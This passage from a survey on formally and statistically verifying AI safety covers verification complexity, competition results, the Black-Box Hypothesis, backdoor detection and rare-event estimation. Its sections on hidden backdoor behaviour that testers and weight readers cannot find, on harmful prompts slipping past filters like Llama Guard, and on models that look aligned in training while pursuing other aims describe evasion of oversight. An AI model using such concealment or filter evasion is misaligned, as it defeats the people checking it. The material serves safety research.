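| Bergsträßer and colleagues | Picks exactly one position | Fixed | Any | EXPSPACE-complete |

In the undecidable case, every run of the transformer ends, but there are infinitely many texts to consider. A transformer of this kind can check whether a text correctly describes a solution to a tiling puzzle, however large, and no algorithm can determine for every such puzzle whether a solution exists.

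A cap on the text's length makes the problem decidable. It is NP-complete if the cap is written as a row of strokes and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary. This difference arises because complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the problem's description, and a cap of one million takes a million strokes but only twenty binary digits. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking the evidence may take exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. The NP result is more informative for a deployed model with a fixed input limit that is not astronomically large. Agarwal agrees that the problem is NP-hard rather than undecidable for deployed language models, which have fixed limits and finite precision.

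With fixed precision, the problem is decidable even without a cap, but it is still NEXPTIME-hard if the model's position encoding can be arbitrary. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved a stronger hardness result for a different kind of attention. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, or whether two of them accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

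The two fixed-precision results differ because their models use different kinds of attention. In the model used by Bergsträßer and colleagues, attention can select the nearest earlier position that matches some condition, no matter how long the text is. Averaging attention is less exact because, in a long text, each tied position gets a share of the weight so small that it rounds to zero. Selecting single positions allows a small transformer to check a long count. In one of their examples, the transformer accepts only texts that count from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a letter after each number and a rule about which letters may follow each other. The shortest such text has 16 numbers. Adding a binary digit doubles that but barely enlarges the transformer. They extend this idea to construct transformers whose shortest accepted text has a length doubly exponential in the size of the transformer.

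Someone testing such a transformer through queries would see only rejections for longer than the universe will last. But if the deployed system limits input length, users could not submit the accepted text either. The EXPSPACE result matters for promises about texts of every length, which a developer can avoid making.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once, although any two of the three are possible.

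Sound and complete verifiers such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou can settle any question about a ReLU network that is in a form they support, but they take exponential time in the worst case.

Bound propagation is sound and tractable. It passes ranges of numbers through the network layer by layer instead of single inputs. In the two-neuron network above, each hidden neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so the method gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. This range is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5, because the method does not track that the two neurons cannot both output 1 for the same input. Loose ranges like this leave many true properties unproved.

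Agarwal suggests building a complete and tractable verifier by certifying every system that scores well enough on a proxy for alignment, such as a learned reward. An aligned system might score badly and not be certified, so the verifier is complete only by the proxy's standard.

Two theorems support the trilemma. The first is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable, which follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP. The second is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. The argument is that a polynomial-time verifier can make only finitely many queries, and some aligned system and some misaligned one answer them all identically, so the verifier must return the same verdict on both.

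The last step holds only if the verifier learns about the system through queries alone. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and two systems that give the same answer to every query can still have different weights. Agarwal writes that even a verifier able to solve any NP problem instantly could not tell a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06 without querying a value between them. This is true only of a verifier with black-box access, since the weights give the threshold directly.

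For a verifier that can read the weights, the trilemma depends only on the NP-completeness theorem and would fail for ReLU networks if P equaled NP. It would still hold for a verifier with only black-box access.

Agarwal also offers an experiment as confirmation, using a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Bound propagation certified this property on sub-squares covering up to 49% of the area but failed on those covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it guaranteed only an output above 0.0002.

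Agarwal reads this as the gap that the query theorem predicts, but bound propagation makes no queries. It certified infinitely many inputs in one pass and stopped at 49% because its ranges grew too wide. With two inputs, 32 neurons have at most 529 on/off patterns, so a complete verifier could have checked the whole square by solving one small linear problem for each. The verifier might well have found a counterexample, since the trained network was only 95% accurate.

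### What current verifiers can prove

The best tools combine bound propagation with splitting. In the two-neuron network, a single cut of the square at b = 0.5 is enough to prove the property. In the lower half, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1. In the upper half, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so the sum is at most 1.5 in both halves. Further splitting, by cutting regions or fixing individual neurons as on or off, tightens the bounds but leaves more pieces to check.

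In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted the rest. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to turn obeys a stated rule across a range of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
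| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Everything in a box drawn around paraphrases of one sentence gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of one brightness step in every pixel value | 123 of 200 |

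Progress has been fast on some of these problems. When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks, a single problem took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The proofs also cover far more than testing could. Each image given to the vision transformers consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, an image has up to about 10^1,465 variants, and a proof covers all of them.

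A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGGNet16 but were harder for the tools to verify. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and their product is harder to bound than a ReLU. The comparison is slightly unfair because the people who set the transformer problems had removed the easy ones.

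Nearly all of these properties require an output to stay the same when one particular input changes slightly. A few cover every state of a system, but only for systems described by two to six numbers. The safeNLP networks have a more obviously relevant purpose, since one of them detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. A new paraphrase might produce numbers outside the box of inputs for which the property was proved.

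Results for language models are much more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify that GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same prediction for the next token when the numbers representing a text change very slightly. For changes up to one particular size, it certified 54% of 50 samples. Its bounds include a safety multiplier, initially 1.5, and tests exposed false certificates. Raising the multiplier to 2 to eliminate them lowered the share to 40%. Because the multiplier was chosen by testing, the certificates are not proofs. They also cover only minute distortions of one text, so they guarantee nothing about a differently worded request.

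Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard tools have to keep the weights and bounds on one graphics processor, and they adapt methods from training large models to spread the load over several. This allows bigger networks, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases a hard problem can split into.

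A sound algorithm can also have an unsound implementation. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those results may be correct, but the problem set contained almost no false properties, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would have lost no points. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that others can check, so that nobody needs to trust the tool.

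### Proofs supplied by the builder

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it was built. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. The verification tool α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in the set made with ReluSplitter, but several other tools failed on many of them. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, and no black-box test would show this difference.

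Builders can also train networks to be easy to verify, though this usually lowers performance somewhat. Ladner and colleagues report that one image classifier trained this way labelled 84% of ordinary test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, a tool could prove that changes of up to two brightness steps would not alter the correct label. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, labelled only 57% of ordinary images correctly.

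David Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

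Asking the builder for the proof avoids part of the complexity problem. An outside verifier must work with whatever network it receives, even one with no short proof of safety. The builder can discard such a network and train another, and the verifier then only has to check the finished proof.

Existing work proves narrower claims. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (May 2026) leaves the language model unverified and attaches machine-checked proofs to the ordinary computations around it. The certificate explicitly lists the assumptions made about the model's answers. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, instead examines one behaviour inside the model, using a finite list of task inputs and a few candidate output tokens. The method extracts the part of the network that seems responsible for the behaviour, and a solver checks claims about that part, such as whether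 it gives the same results as the full model on that task. These checks do not cover inputs outside the list.

### Specifying harm and modelling the world

Critics of this programme mostly accept that the proofs are possible but doubt that anyone can state what to prove. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification works by deduction from a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to one. Even with such rules, he adds, a prover would need accurate models and accurate data about the starting conditions. He thinks engineers have known this for decades and is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed it.

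Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving biological safety would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and researchers do not yet know what much of human RNA does. He supports using AI to write verified software but does not think it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems, partly because systems restricted in this way would lose out to less restricted ones.

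A problem set from the verification competition shows the difficulty on a small scale. The task is to prove that a neural network keeps a four-rotor drone stable. Stating it requires a description of how the drone moves, so the researchers trained another small neural network to approximate that motion in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, but its proofs concern the approximate drone. Whether a real drone stays stable depends on how good the approximation is, and no proof about the network can establish that.

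Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They ask only for a model of the world with enough detail for the specification in question. Where possible, the model should be pessimistic, allowing for more than can really happen. For example, a model of the drone could treat every wind up to storm strength as possible. The proof would then hold even if the weather forecast were wrong, but some good controllers would not get a proof.

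This works when people know roughly what they are leaving out, but Großmann gives an example where they do not. An AI system helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes dangerous. No world model written beforehand could have included the pathogen, and one pessimistic enough to allow for such a pathogen would rule out most drug research.

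Defenders of formal methods reply that AI is quickly making proofs easier to produce. The competition supports them, since the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was written mainly by an AI model in two months and the organisers counted no errors against it. This progress helps most with properties that somebody can already state precisely, such as "this agent takes only actions from the approved list". It helps much less with "this agent never causes serious harm", because we lack a definition of harm and a model of everything that could lead to it.

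## Whether reading the code helps: the Black-Box Hypothesis

Complexity theorists have asked whether having a program's code makes it easier to check a precisely stated property than only being able to run the program. The code clearly helps for a program as simple as "return 0", but the open question is whether it helps general methods, which have to work on every program.

*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two readings of Rice's theorem. The first is that all anyone can do with a program is run it. The second is that every nontrivial question about what programs do is at least as hard as the halting problem. If the first reading also held for finite programs, white-box access would give a general-purpose auditor no large advantage over black-box access.

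### Scaling down Rice's theorem

The finite programs in this research are Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates that take n bits and output one. Trying all 2^n inputs answers any question about a circuit's behaviour, as it does for a fixed-size network, so the relevant measure is how long the answer takes.

Simply replacing "undecidable" with "slow" in Rice's theorem gives a false statement. For example, running a circuit once answers the semantic question "Does this circuit output 0 when every input bit is 0?" Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, noticed that answering this question doesn't require the circuit's code. They therefore conjectured that whenever an efficient algorithm can decide a semantic property from the circuit, an efficient algorithm can also decide it from queries and an upper bound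 on the circuit's size. "Efficient" means that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, may make random choices, and is right at least two thirds of the time on every circuit. The size bound is included so that the algorithm making queries has an amount of time comparable to that of the algorithm reading the circuit.

Barak and colleagues called this conjecture the "Scaled-down Rice's Theorem". Its usual name is now the Black-Box Hypothesis.

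### Does any input give output 1?

The central example is the question of whether a circuit ever outputs 1. If 1 stands for forbidden behaviour, this is the same as asking whether the system is always safe.

A tester who has seen only 0s cannot rule out a 1 on an input she has not tried, so she must make all 2^n queries to be certain. A computer making a billion queries a second finishes the 1,048,576 queries for n = 20 in about a millisecond. With n = 60, the same computer needs 36 years. With n = 300, the test takes about 2 × 10^90 queries, which is out of reach for any computer. Choosing inputs at random hardly helps, because k queries find a single hidden 1 with probability at most k/2^n. Even a quantum computer needs about 2^(n/2) queries, or about 10^45 when n = 300.

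Deciding whether any input makes a circuit we can read output 1 is called Circuit-SAT, and its difficulty depends on the circuit. Suppose a circuit compares each of its 300 input bits with a stored value and outputs 1 only if all of them match. A reader can find the dangerous input immediately by copying out the stored values. Another circuit might output 1 when its input solves a certain logic puzzle. A reader can see from that circuit what the puzzle is, but still has to solve it.

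Circuit-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast general method for solving it is unlikely, but nobody has ruled one out. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that solving it with only black-box access provably takes exponential time, while no nontrivial lower bound is known when the circuit is available.

### Why "never" is so hard to test

Sensitivity measures how much a property of a function depends on single outputs. A property's sensitivity at a given function is the number of inputs for which flipping the output on that input alone would change whether the function has the property.

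A function of two bits has a truth table with four entries. For the property "never outputs 1", the sensitivity at 0000 is 4, because flipping any entry breaks the property. At 0100 it is 1, because only flipping the second entry restores the property. At 0110 it is 0, because no single flip restores it.

A property with high sensitivity takes many black-box queries to test. If flipping one entry would change the right verdict, a tester has to look at that entry with probability at least two thirds, or she will miss the difference too often. When s entries each have this effect, she needs about two thirds of s queries on average. "Never does X" has the highest possible sensitivity, 2^n, at every system that complies with it, so perfect behaviour doesn't make a system easier to certify.

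Claims about failure rates have the same problem if they must be decided exactly. If a system fails on exactly the number of inputs allowed by the claim "at most one input in a million fails", one more failure anywhere would make the claim false, so the output on nearly every input matters. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that any nontrivial property that depends only on how many inputs give 1 has a sensitivity of at least 2^n/2 at some function with a small circuit. Testers can still estimate failure rates with few queries because they accept a margin of error and do not try to distinguish a system just below the limit from one just above it.

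### What a proof or a refutation would mean

If the Black-Box Hypothesis is true, NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithm, so proving the hypothesis would also prove that P ≠ NP. An efficient algorithm for Circuit-SAT would decide from the circuit whether any input gives 1. By the hypothesis, there would then be an efficient way to decide this from queries alone, but no such way exists.

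Refuting it seems hard as well. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if Circuit-SAT has a reasonably fast algorithm, and they prove this for an important class of possible counterexamples. Their argument turns a method for reading circuits into a method for solving Circuit-SAT:

1. Suppose an efficient algorithm A can decide some property from any circuit, and that the property is highly sensitive at a function f, which has a small circuit.
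2. Take a circuit C. The aim is to find out whether C ever outputs 1. A standard randomised technique reduces this to cases in which at most one input makes C output 1.
3. Build a circuit that computes f but reverses the output wherever C outputs 1. If C never does, the new circuit computes f exactly. Otherwise it differs from f on a single input.
4. Shift C's inputs by a random amount, so that any difference falls on a random input. Since f is sensitive at many inputs, there is a fair chance that the difference changes whether the function has the property.
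5. Run A on the new circuit and on the circuit for f. If the verdicts differ, C outputs 1 somewhere.

If half of all inputs are sensitive, one attempt detects the 1 at least a quarter of the time, and repeating the attempt makes a miss very unlikely. When sensitivity is lower but still exponential, a further technique raises the success rate. The result is a family of circuits that solves Circuit-SAT in far fewer than 2^n steps. The theorem guarantees only that this family exists, because each circuit needs a built-in copy of a suitable f, and there may be no known way to find one.

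An exact failure rate depends only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, note that if both sides may use such built-in information, reading the circuit helps with properties of this kind if and only if Circuit-SAT has small circuits. A general shortcut for checking "never does X" or "fails on at most this many inputs" would therefore give a shortcut for Circuit-SAT.

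Other kinds of property might still refute the hypothesis. In 2017, one obstacle to a full proof of the hypothesis was that nobody had proved the Sensitivity Conjecture, which implies that any property needing very many queries is highly sensitive at some function. Hao Huang proved the conjecture in 2019, but that function may have no small circuit, and step 1 requires one.

In 2021, Chapman and Williams described the original hypothesis as a major open problem, and it still seems to be open. *Fine-Grained Complexity via Quantum Natural Proofs* (2025) relies on a similar conjecture that having a short description of a function does not help a quantum computer decide certain properties of the function faster.

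### A case where code reveals more

Barak and colleagues found a setting in which reading the code does help, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes they exist.

Someone who has a program's code can give it to another program as input. Suppose one program outputs a secret value β on a secret input α, and outputs 0 on every other input. A second program takes code as input and outputs 1 if that code turns α into β. Anyone who has the first program's code can give it to the second and get a 1. A tester who can only query the first program has no code to give the second, and she will almost certainly never guess α, so she cannot distinguish the first program from one that always outputs 0.

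Barak and colleagues develop this idea into a family of single circuits. Given any efficient program that computes the same function as a circuit in the family, a reader can quickly reconstruct the original circuit. A tester with only queries cannot predict one particular bit of that circuit's description noticeably better than by guessing. That bit is the same for every program with the same behaviour, so reading the code reveals a semantic property that queries cannot.

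This refutes the "promise" version of the hypothesis, in which the reader only has to be right about circuits from a specified family. It does not refute the original version, which concerns properties that a reader can decide for every circuit, because the reader here may have no good answer for circuits outside the family.

The family also shows that no efficient method can turn every program into a "virtual black box", whose code reveals no more than queries would. A developer therefore cannot count on any scrambling method to make white-box access no more revealing than black-box access for every program. But Barak and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, and it gives no reason to expect a trained network's secrets to be as easy to read.

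### Simple programs and weak analysts

Reading the code helps for some simple programs, and the proof depends on no unproved assumption. One example is the read-once branching program, a flow chart that checks each input bit at most once on any path. Such a program can output 1 exactly if some path leads from the start to an output of 1, and a reader can check this quickly by tracing the arrows. A tester who can only query the program needs exponentially many queries to determine whether it can output 1.

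By contrast, having the code saves little for monotone read-once formulas, as with the single-threshold classifier. These formulas combine bits with AND and OR, without NOT, and use each bit only once. A tester can reconstruct the whole formula without the code from about n² queries.

Chapman and Williams instead limit the analyst, and they prove the hypothesis in this setting. Their simplest analysts are circuits with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Such a circuit cannot determine whether a long string has an odd number of 1s unless it is enormous. If one of these analysts could decide some nontrivial semantic property of circuits, it could also solve this problem. For any string y, one can write a circuit that counts the 1s in y, then behaves like a circuit with the property if the count is odd and like a circuit without it if the count is even. The analyst's verdict on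 this circuit would reveal whether the count is odd, which the analyst cannot determine. These analysts therefore cannot decide any nontrivial semantic property, even with the complete code.

In a related result, the programs may have d layers of gates and the analyst has only d − 1. The analyst again cannot decide any nontrivial semantic property, even if it is much larger than the programs it examines. Real auditors are far more capable than these analysts, so the theorems do not directly limit them. But the theorems do show that access to code is useless to an analyst who cannot carry out the code's computations.

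### Cheap filters for expensive models

These results carry over to neural networks because ReLU neurons can implement logic gates, much as they encoded the clauses of a 3-SAT puzzle. But an auditor examines one network, which may be much easier to read than the worst case.

A network may also be much harder to verify if somebody has built it to resist inspection. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) note in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that, under common cryptographic assumptions, a model can have hidden behaviour that no efficient tester will find and that, in some cases, even an efficient reader of the weights cannot detect.

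Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove a similar limit for filters, the separate programs that screen a language model's prompts or answers. In their first theorem, the designers of a prompt filter can query the model, but the deployed filter cannot see the model's weights. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes the existence of one-way functions and of time-lock puzzles, which take at least a set amount of computation to solve.

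The difference in computing power between filter and model is realistic. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and that larger filters would add cost and delay. The theorem shows only that some models defeat every low-compute filter. Ball and colleagues consider this enough, because an outsider's filter must work whatever is inside the model. A company designing a filter for its own model has an easier task, which the theorem does not rule out.

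Their second theorem covers filters that also see the answer, even if they run for longer than the model. It applies only when judging harm takes far longer than either the model or the filter can run, as with the long-term effects of a complicated business plan. If harm is easy to recognise in the text, an output filter is simple to build.

In their experiments, Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 prompts written to make models misbehave, and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79%. Both filters are small, and ordinary weaknesses in training could explain their mistakes without any cryptographic barrier.

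Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to models' weights, but their theorems only partly support this. The theorems show that screening from outside with little computation can fail, but not that access to the weights would reveal the problem, and the results on hidden behaviour show that sometimes it would not. For prompt filters, too little computation is as much an obstacle as lack of access.

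### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) study whether a defender can recognise a trigger when somebody uses it, and so block it. This is a more modest task than finding hidden behaviour in advance.

They define the task as a game. An attacker picks a function, and one input is then chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different output on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. She may read the full description of the function she receives. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical.

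A defender with unlimited time succeeds reliably if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. It is 1 for classifiers with a single threshold and higher for more flexible classes. The defender learns a new function from random examples of the given function's behaviour, then compares its prediction on the suspicious input with the actual output. Since the examples are unlikely to include any altered input, the new function usually predicts the original function's output. She repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.

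This defence uses the function only as a source of examples, so it would also work with black-box access if the defender knew the class. It runs quickly whenever the class can be learned quickly.

Reading the code can be even faster for decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender raises an alarm if that leaf is too deep.

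Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A leaf at depth 30 receives at most one input in 2^30, so a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching depth 30 or deeper. If the original and altered trees both sent the trigger to a leaf shallower than depth 30, they would disagree on at least one input in 2^58. An attacker who must change the output on a smaller fraction of inputs will almost always need a deep leaf, which the check flags. The check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples. It uses the leaf's depth, which the tree's outputs do not show.

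No efficient defence exists for circuits in general, again under cryptographic assumptions. One of these is that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original. This scrambling is weaker than the virtual black box, and cryptographers have constructed it from well-studied assumptions. Trained networks lie between decision trees and scrambled circuits, but the theory does not determine where.

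### Estimating rare behaviour from the inside

ARC also works on estimating how often a model does something, using less computation than running it on random inputs would take. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3a + 4b), where a and b are independent random numbers from the standard bell curve. The sum 3a + 4b also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The neuron's average output is then 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, and its output exceeds 25 about three times in ten million. A tester would need millions of runs to see one output above 25, but the calculation uses only the two weights.

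Large networks are not so simple. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) began with methods that still run the model. Wu and Hilton estimated how often small language models with one, two or four layers would have a given token as their top choice on random text of a specified kind. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

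One group of methods uses gradients to search for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the bias the search introduces. The other fits a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolates to cases that never occurred. The best of these extrapolation methods splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, so 65,000 runs yield about 4 billion artificial sets. Both groups did better than ordinary sampling, and the search methods did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search fails if it cannot find a single example, as would happen with a well-hidden behaviour.

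In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) examined where these methods go wrong. For the rarest tokens, searching often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. Recombination tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Their own method estimates how often activations get part of the way towards the rare output, then how often those get further, and multiplies the results. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, so an auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it. None of these methods gives a guaranteed upper limit,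 so they cannot verify a claim about rates.

The larger aim of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to replace sampling with deduction from the network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a detector declares an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. If each holds one time in a million and they are independent, catastrophes happen about once in 10^18 cases. Sampling would take around 10^18 runs to confirm this, but someone who knows the structure can measure the three conditions separately with about 3 million runs. The estimate depends on the conditions being independent, and if they tend to occur together, the true rate could be as high as one in a million.

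ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average behaviour deductively, at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time. The conjectured explanation is at most a constant factor longer than the network, and people might not be able to understand it. The conjecture is partly informal because ARC has not formally defined what makes an estimate deductive.

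*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for one kind of network. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The method extends the bell-curve calculation above. It describes the activations in each layer by their averages, how they vary together, and further numbers that measure departures from a bell curve. It calculates each layer's description from the previous layer's using the weights, without running the network. Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, the method reaches high accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

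In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events, estimating probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30% in the computing time that sampling needs for 5,695 runs. With that many runs, sampling would usually have seen no such event.

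These networks were untrained, with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, trained networks, to be much more difficult. The method relies on the many small effects in a random network averaging out. Training creates effects that don't average out, and so would planting a trigger. The accuracy guarantee also holds only on average over random weights, so it does not conflict with the hardness results for worst-case networks.

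If the approach did extend to trained models, developers could estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce it, without having seen an example, as Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* emphasises. Black-box testing cannot offer this. The announcement of the MLP result, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, suggests that the approach could expose a model that behaves well on every training input while pursuing other aims. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the research programme "an ambitious bet".

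Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will need a record of the training as well as the final weights. ARC plans to build up the explanation while the network trains, using up to about as much computation as the training itself. A developer could do this, but an auditor with only the finished weights could not.

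## How much a finite number of tests can show

Auditors who cannot calculate a failure rate from a network's weights have to run the network and count its failures. The best possible result is zero failures, and how strongly it supports a low failure rate depends on how many tests they ran and where the tests came from.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p for which this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ 2.996. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying bound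 to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

A million tests without a failure give an upper limit of three failures per million uses. If people use the model a billion times a day, that limit still allows 3,000 failures a day. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower limit stays at zero when no harmful output appears, so such tests cannot distinguish a model that fails rarely from one that never fails. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of use.

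Models with similarly high accuracy can still have substantially different failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared models that were all more than 99.9% accurate and found that their estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. Supporting a claim of 99.999% accuracy takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that they represent how customers use the model, and testers can easily violate both assumptions. A thousand rewordings of ten requests are not a thousand independent tests, because results for the same request tend to be similar. And p is the failure rate on the population the testers sampled, so the limit doesn't apply to customers who use the model differently.

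### What a clean result is worth

Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of harmful prompts, and it passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. This result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. Passing the benchmark is therefore good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

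Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per attempt than a benchmark provides per prompt. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, would break an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns and a safe one in 10%. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. By Kaur's calculation, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence about whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. But if the team would break safe and unsafe models equally often, an unsuccessful campaign is no evidence that the model is safe, however high the team's success rate.

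These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Researchers can learn how often a red team would find a deliberately hidden behaviour only by testing the team on models whose hidden behaviours they already know.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with civil airliners, which had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. For even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure.

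In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long it would take to test for such requirements. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average with ten copies running continuously, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, almost twelve times as much total testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

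Other kinds of evidence, such as a development method that has worked every time so far, add only limited assurance. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good models in a row would therefore give about a 92% chance that the eleventh is good, provided it resembles the others.

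Redundancy has a similar problem. Butler and Finelli describe three separately written programs that vote on each answer. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But showing that two programs fail together this rarely takes as many tests as directly showing that the whole system fails this rarely. Separately written programs also tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Developers who put several safety filters around a language model have the same problem if they multiply the filters' failure rates.

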